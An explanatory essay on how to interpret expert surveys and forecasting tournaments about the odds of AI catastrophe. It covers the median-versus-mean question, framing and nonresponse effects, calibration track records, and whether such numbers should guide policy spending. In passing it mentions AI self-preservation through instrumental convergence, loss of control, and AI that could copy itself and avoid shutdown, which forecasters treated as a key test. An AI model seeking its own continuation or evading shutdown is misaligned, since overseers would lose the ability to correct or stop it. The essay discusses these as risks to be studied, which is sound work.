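# Median or high estimates: which expert odds of AI catastrophe should guide policy?

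## What AI researchers said when surveyed, from 2016 on

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer has stayed at about 5%, but a large share of respondents say 10% or more, and some say far more. A government could plan around the median, the average, or the answers of the most worried. It could also give the answers no weight in policy, on the grounds that they are guesses about an event with no precedent.

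The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the average, and a few high answers can pull it up. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried researcher then lowers their answer to 20%, the mean drops to 7.6% but the median stays at 5%. Real answers about AI catastrophe are distributed roughly like this, with many low answers and a few much higher ones.

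Both figures can also mislead for reasons unrelated to averaging. Critics of AI Impacts' work have raised concerns about framing effects, in which the wording or presentation of a question changes people's answers, and non-response bias, in which the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who ignore it.

### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, its lead researcher, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys, the group contacted authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it expanded the pool to everyone whose email address it could find who had published in any of six leading venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported 2,778 responses from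 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

The results of the 2024 wave are long overdue. Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and the page still had that wording in June 2026. So the 2023 figures, now three years old, are still the ones to use.

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about catastrophe. The overall-impact question asked them to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). On that assumption, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

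AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three wordings of the other question. The basic wording asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species (an extinction-level outcome, for short). The loss-of-control wording replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

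| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control causes one | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes one within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the overall-impact question, the median estimate for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave high estimates, meaning 10% or more, fell from 48% to 38%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% even when opinion shifts. For the two wordings of the extinction question that AI Impacts used in both years, the mean and the share of high estimates hardly changed.

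High estimates are common among the researchers surveyed. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave estimates of at least 10%. The share was highest, a slight majority, on the question about loss of control, where the median was 10%. On the question about AI's overall impact, one respondent in ten gave 25% or more.

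Some of the people who see a serious chance of disaster are optimistic overall. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### What a change of wording does

The loss-of-control wording describes a narrower event than the basic wording, because AI advances could also cause human extinction in other ways, such as through a war that people fight with weapons AI designed. The narrower event therefore cannot be more probable. Yet the respondents who saw the narrower wording gave higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%.

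Each respondent saw only one wording, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should give the groups similar opinions, so their answers are incoherent when taken together. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, based on the published standard deviations, and the 2022 wave had a gap in the same direction. A likelier cause is the "conjunction fallacy", which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often rate a specific story as more probable than the general event that contains it, because the story is easier to picture.

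The overall-impact question also produced an out-of-line result, this time a low one. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, a little over half the mean that the same pool of people gave for the basic extinction wording. It should have been higher, because the "extremely bad" category includes extinction and respondents had to assume that very capable machines will exist. The question's format may explain the low figure, since respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the last one than if they were asked about it alone.

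Respondents' technical forecasts were even more sensitive to wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every *task* by 2047, but the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Wording alone can therefore easily produce a twofold difference between medians.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked them for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual form. Dividing 5% by a full million would give 1 in 20 million.

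Grace replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which do not look like attempts to express a tiny fraction. She also argues that if seeing a few rare events for comparison made people's estimates more realistic, researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects should give lower numbers than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. She knew of no repeat of the experiment, and she points out that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers to be more reliable.

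These are good arguments against the idea that respondents wrote 5% and meant one in a million. They are weaker against the worry that many people have no settled number in mind and take their cue from the scale. A percentage box encourages whole numbers, while a mention of lightning strikes encourages very small fractions. Giving the "1 in X" version to a random subset of AI researchers would largely settle the matter, and the next ESPAI would be an obvious place to do it.

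### The 85% who did not answer

A response rate of 15% is respectable for a poll of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis by which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people can expect about 10%. Still, the 38% of respondents who gave high estimates (10% or more) on the overall-impact question are only about 6% of all the researchers AI Impacts reached. The true share of high estimates among all those researchers could be anywhere from 6%, if every nonrespondent would have answered below 10%, to 91%, if every nonrespondent would have answered 10% or more.

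Neither extreme is believable. The published figure would be badly wrong if the true share were 20%, but then only about 17% of non-respondents could hold high estimates, compared with 38% of respondents. For the gap to be that large, researchers' opinions of the risk would have to strongly affect whether they took part.

The way AI Impacts ran the survey makes it hard to believe that worried researchers were overrepresented. Its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid $50 for an estimated 16 minutes' work, which should attract people without strong views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also calculated that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried.

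The strongest evidence that campaigners within the sample do not explain the 5% median comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and described "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this." Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to take a survey to promote their opinion of it.

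This check is better evidence that the median is free of response bias than that the high estimates are. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question had a median of 9%, so if they were more willing to take part, they could have raised the mean and the share of high answers without changing the overall median. Also, if people who cannot remember thinking about AI's social impact give the same figure as everyone else, much of the 5% median reflects guesses made on the spot.

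Some researchers decline to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told a reporter for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the 2023 questions. In 2024 AI Impacts offered people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI. That is too few answers to show how many researchers decline because of their views.

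Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work. She suspects that busy senior people do the same and that the sample leans towards juniors. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the people AI Impacts contacted as a whole. But this seems to make little difference to the results. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their current field.

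Other gaps in the sample may have had the opposite effect. People in Asia were also less likely to answer, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a median probability of 10% for an extinction-level outcome, twice the North American and European figure. A perfectly representative sample might therefore have been a little more worried.

### Objections to the questions themselves

Dietterich's main complaint was that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some make respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher accepts. The second point is fair about the overall-impact question. It does not apply to the three wordings of the extinction question, which don't make that assumption and drew higher average answers.

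He also doubts that most respondents do anything like a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to people who do. Grace partly agrees. She calls the answers rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated study and that nobody should treat as exact. But she argues that any decision to speed up or restrain a technology is already a bet on the future, and she would rather base it on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on the unstated guess of whichever official makes it. She adds that people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the survey disproves this whatever the exact figure is.

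Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such talk draws attention away from harms already under way. The loss-of-control wording does name a broad mechanism, and it drew higher answers, which is a small test of his first objection. But van Erven is right that nobody knows what the respondents were picturing, and Grace lists this among the survey's weaknesses. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers many outcomes, some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she thinks the probability of literal extinction may be only a small part of the total. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI "wipes out humanity" therefore overstate what the respondents said.

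Mitchell also objected to the choice of venues. The six that AI Impacts used leave out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Widening the pool from two venues to six in 2023 made no notable difference to opinion, which is mildly reassuring, but all six are technical venues, so the comparison cannot show how ethicists would have answered.

Another objection concerns AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is widespread. Grace replies that such funding has been easy to find without having to please anyone, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents, which would make little sense if the aim were a biased sample.

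### Other samples and other questions

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, offered no payment, and received 4,260 usable responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey; the usable responses come to about 4%. The team criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and for using a format that hides doubt and diversity. Instead of asking for probabilities, they therefore asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI.

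Only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The 3% is a slight underestimate, because the team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, and ESPAI's wording would cover some of those. The three groups together make up at most about 8%, assuming nobody was in more than one.

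This result does not conflict with a 5% median. A researcher might put the chance of an extinction-level outcome from AI at 5% and be nearly certain that AI will flood elections with fabricated video. Asked for a single worry, that researcher may well name the videos, which are closer and far more likely. The answer shows what comes to mind first, but almost nothing about the size of the other risk. Where the two surveys asked about similar things, their results were consistent. In ESPAI, too, more respondents (86%) thought the spread of false information deserved serious concern than any other scenario.

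The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says its survey answers are valuable for what they reveal about perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. That is a sensible reading. But the headline continues "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far, because the 97% who named something else may have been unconcerned about extinction or may have ranked it second.

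The choice of experts can change the answer even more than the choice of question. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the field that works to prevent such outcomes, the median estimate was 25%, five times ESPAI's usual figure. A higher figure was to be expected, since people tend to enter that field because they think the danger is large.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that ordinary researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments, but it could equally mean that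 worried people go looking for the arguments. Grace and colleagues warn of the same ambiguity in their own data on how much thought respondents had given the subject, and neither survey can resolve it.

Surveys also define disaster differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Insurance industry losses could reach that financial threshold in a bad year, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside ESPAI's.

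Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey wanted to slow or stop work on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had said the same of faster progress. These results are weak evidence of a shift towards caution, because the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researcher. Nor can we infer how likely researchers think a catastrophe is from the pace they prefer. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may want a halt, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they believe less careful developers would carry on.

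## Whose forecasts proved accurate, 2022 to 2026

Surveys don't show which experts to trust, so researchers have turned to track records, and in particular to calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten will occur. Nobody can check a single forecast of human extinction this way, but researchers can score people on many smaller questions. They hoped the best scorers would also have the most reliable views on catastrophe.

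Collective forecasts tend to be well calibrated on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, in which predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened. However, forecasts in some high-stakes areas were systematically biased, and the forecasts looked hours to years ahead, not to 2100. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, also earned that record mostly on questions about the next two years or less.

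### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. (One of the institute's posts swaps the two numbers.) Participants made forecasts first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments.

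The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters.

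*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower odds of catastrophe from every source. The institute was testing that skill as a possible early sign of reliability, but someone can predict other forecasters' answers accurately and still be wrong about AI.

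The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that entering such a tournament is routine for a superforecaster but odd for an expert, so the experts who stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas. Though speculative, this is a good reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

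### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a smaller group and much longer conversations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

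The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small shift was not all due to the debate. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

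Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

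The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out.

Much of the gap was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the median probability of a severely bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Those estimates are much closer than 20% and 0.12%, although the thousand-year question also included less final disasters, such as a lasting collapse in human well-being.

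The sceptics did not think their own numbers were reassuring, either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

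| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 (the product of the four ratios between the columns). But all four reflect the same surge in language models, so they count for little more than one observation.

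The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by a factor of 60 and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. So the experts may have come closer on AI partly because they expected faster technological change in general, and AI happened to advance quickly.

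Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas.

The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, though it did not beat the trend formula. This is evidence for using the median to combine many people's probabilities into one. It is weaker evidence on whether the median is better than the mean, because the comparison was with individuals.

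The organisers most wanted to find a link between accuracy and views on long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions are a weak test, and the next large batch resolves in 2030. One question in that batch is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

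### How the AI researchers' forecasts did

Events have also tested forecasts by ESPAI's respondents. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year. The combined forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

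A median forecast date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes earlier, so one early arrival does not prove bad calibration. But the respondents also predicted far too late a date for a related task, proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. They gave AI even odds of doing this within 22 years, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems.

The researchers surveyed in "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" did better on software. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help, and coding agents can now do both. They also forecast that AI would take 17 years to be able to wire a new house, which is too far off to judge yet.

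Some forecasts were too early. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents gave even odds that by about 2022 AI would fold laundry as well as shop staff and beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds. Neither had happened when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 forecasts in 2023, though it judged them "just right" overall. The cases where AI progressed much faster than forecast came later.

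ESPAI is harder to score on the largest question, when machines will outdo people at everything, because its dates for "all tasks" (2047) and "all occupations" (2116) are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that respondents may have read "occupations" as including physical work, or as asking when employers would adopt the machines.

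Even the "all tasks" date depended on the form of the question. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. ESPAI therefore yields several forecasts of human-level AI, and some will look much more accurate than others whatever happens.

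In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compares more recent forecasts with events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He also reports that early results from ESPAI's December 2024 wave give a median of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem, no earlier than the previous year's median.

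He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

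Todd chose which forecasts to score, and forecasters look more accurate in other selections. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's one clear miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%.

Some of Todd's forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute launched LEAP publicly in November 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by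 2040.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups expected the longest task AI could do at that reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A new model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

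### Does faster progress mean more danger?

Many people who gave low odds of catastrophe also expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. That mistake alone doesn't show that they underestimated the danger too.

The best support for this comes from LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' odds of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

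So by their own numbers, experts who now think the rapid scenario is more likely should raise their estimates of catastrophe. If these two scenarios were the only ones, someone who moved from a 20% to a 60% chance of rapid progress would go from 3.6% to 6.8%, which is less than double. Even someone certain of rapid progress would only reach 10%.

The panel's actual probability of rapid progress is not available for this calculation. *Introducing LEAP* put it at 23%, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030, not how likely rapid progress was.

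The follow-up with 22 people gives another reason to revise the low estimates. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate depended partly on their expectation that AI would take centuries to become the dominant force. If that happens this century, some of the harm they expected over a thousand years would come before 2100.

But in the same project, Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities would do little to settle the argument. The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals or whether governments will respond in time. A better test was whether independent evaluators would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even learning the result would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. If years of progress passed without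 such a finding, the worried group would become less worried.

AI's effects on the world have also grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe would be an effect on the world, so forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may not be underestimating the odds of catastrophe.

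Experts' catastrophe forecasts also haven't obviously risen with the pace of AI. In 2022, the XPT's experts gave a 12% chance of the disaster in question. After four years of surprises, LEAP's experts gave the same kind of disaster a 10% chance, even in the rapid scenario. The comparison is rough because LEAP draws on a wider range of professions. But if faster progress had convinced experts in general that the danger was far greater than they had thought, LEAP's figure should be well above the XPT's.

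## The argument over using the numbers in policy, 2024 to 2026

A government that wants to act on expert opinion needs a pooling rule, a method for turning many people's probabilities into one. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other puts it at 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Another rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.6%. To use it, you convert each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability.

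Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a quarter and cost 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth buying if it lowers the expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) by more than it costs. At the mean estimate, the measure saves a quarter of 5.9%, or about 1.5%, so it is worth buying. At the median it saves only 0.25%, and at the geometric mean about 0.4%, so it is not worth buying at either.

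The case for the mean is that an official who has no idea which expert is right should give each a one-in-ten chance of being right, which makes the official's own probability 5.9%. The case for the median is that an extreme answer is probably a mistake, so it should count only as one vote on the high side. The tenth expert's answer largely determines the mean, which would still be 5% if the other nine had said one in a million. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. It would drop to about 0.3% if just one of the nine had said one in a billion, while the mean and median would hardly change. We can't determine from any of these calculations whether the tenth expert knows something the others don't.

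The choice between median and mean matters less for many real decisions, because it changes the result only when a measure's cost falls within a certain range. ESPAI's median is 5% and its mean is about 16%. With those figures, a measure that cuts the risk by a quarter passes a cost-benefit test on both if it costs less than 1.25% of the loss from a catastrophe, and fails on both if it costs more than about 4%.

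### The case against using any of the numbers

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that governments should not use any of these figures. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with how people normally justify a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Others have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes substitute for a reference class. Scientists estimate the risk from huge asteroids by extrapolating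 from thousands of small impacts, and they can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

That leaves personal judgement, and the XPT's participants gave estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because scores don't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions and know the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

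F is the better forecaster, but a 95% chance of seeing that in the scores would require about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what actually happened, while the Brier score uses the squared gap between the forecast and the result. So many forecasts are needed because G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point, so luck on the other questions affects the scores far more than G's errors do.

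The number of forecasts needed falls quickly as the probabilities get larger. If p is the lowest probability G gives, the number grows as 1/p⁴ under the logarithmic score and as 1/p⁶ under the Brier score. If G never went below 10%, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score and a million under the Brier score. So the argument is much weaker against someone who habitually says 10% than against someone who habitually says 1%.

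The task in the example is also harder than it needs to be. If F and G answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, their luck would mostly cancel out. By a similar calculation, it would then take roughly 100,000 forecasts to expose the 1% floor and 1,000 to expose the 10% floor, under either score. If the organisers asked only about events that F put below 10%, about a hundred questions would expose the 10% floor. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction by AI, and no scoring method solves that problem.

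They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to estimate high.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on campaigners, who use high estimates to justify restricting what people may do. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely disadvantage the people who use those models.

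A reader who commented on the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the danger is high. This reply is fair, because the burden-of-proof argument is about who must justify coercion and gives no reason to think that the risk is low. The argument is strongest against bans and much weaker against precautions that impose little burden.

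Defenders of forecasting also reply that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has already made a vague forecast. Numbers show how far apart two people are and whether they are changing their minds. In the ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus raised their collective estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% to 70%, while commentators were publishing confident articles that it wouldn't happen. Wars have many precedents, though, so this success is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. Numbers also don't guarantee clarity. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

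Another commenter pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what a measure would achieve, which a p(doom) doesn't include. With an asteroid, we can say what would happen if nobody did anything. But AI companies already do some safety work because customers want reliable products, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. This is the most serious objection to using the estimates to set a budget.

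### What economists would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known attempt to use such odds in policy in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when writing safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that comes to 5–10% of income a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

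Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He claims only that societies are willing to pay a lot to avoid deaths, not that 4% was the right amount.

In the baseline version of his model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Even with no weight given to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If future people's lives are given even modest weight, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

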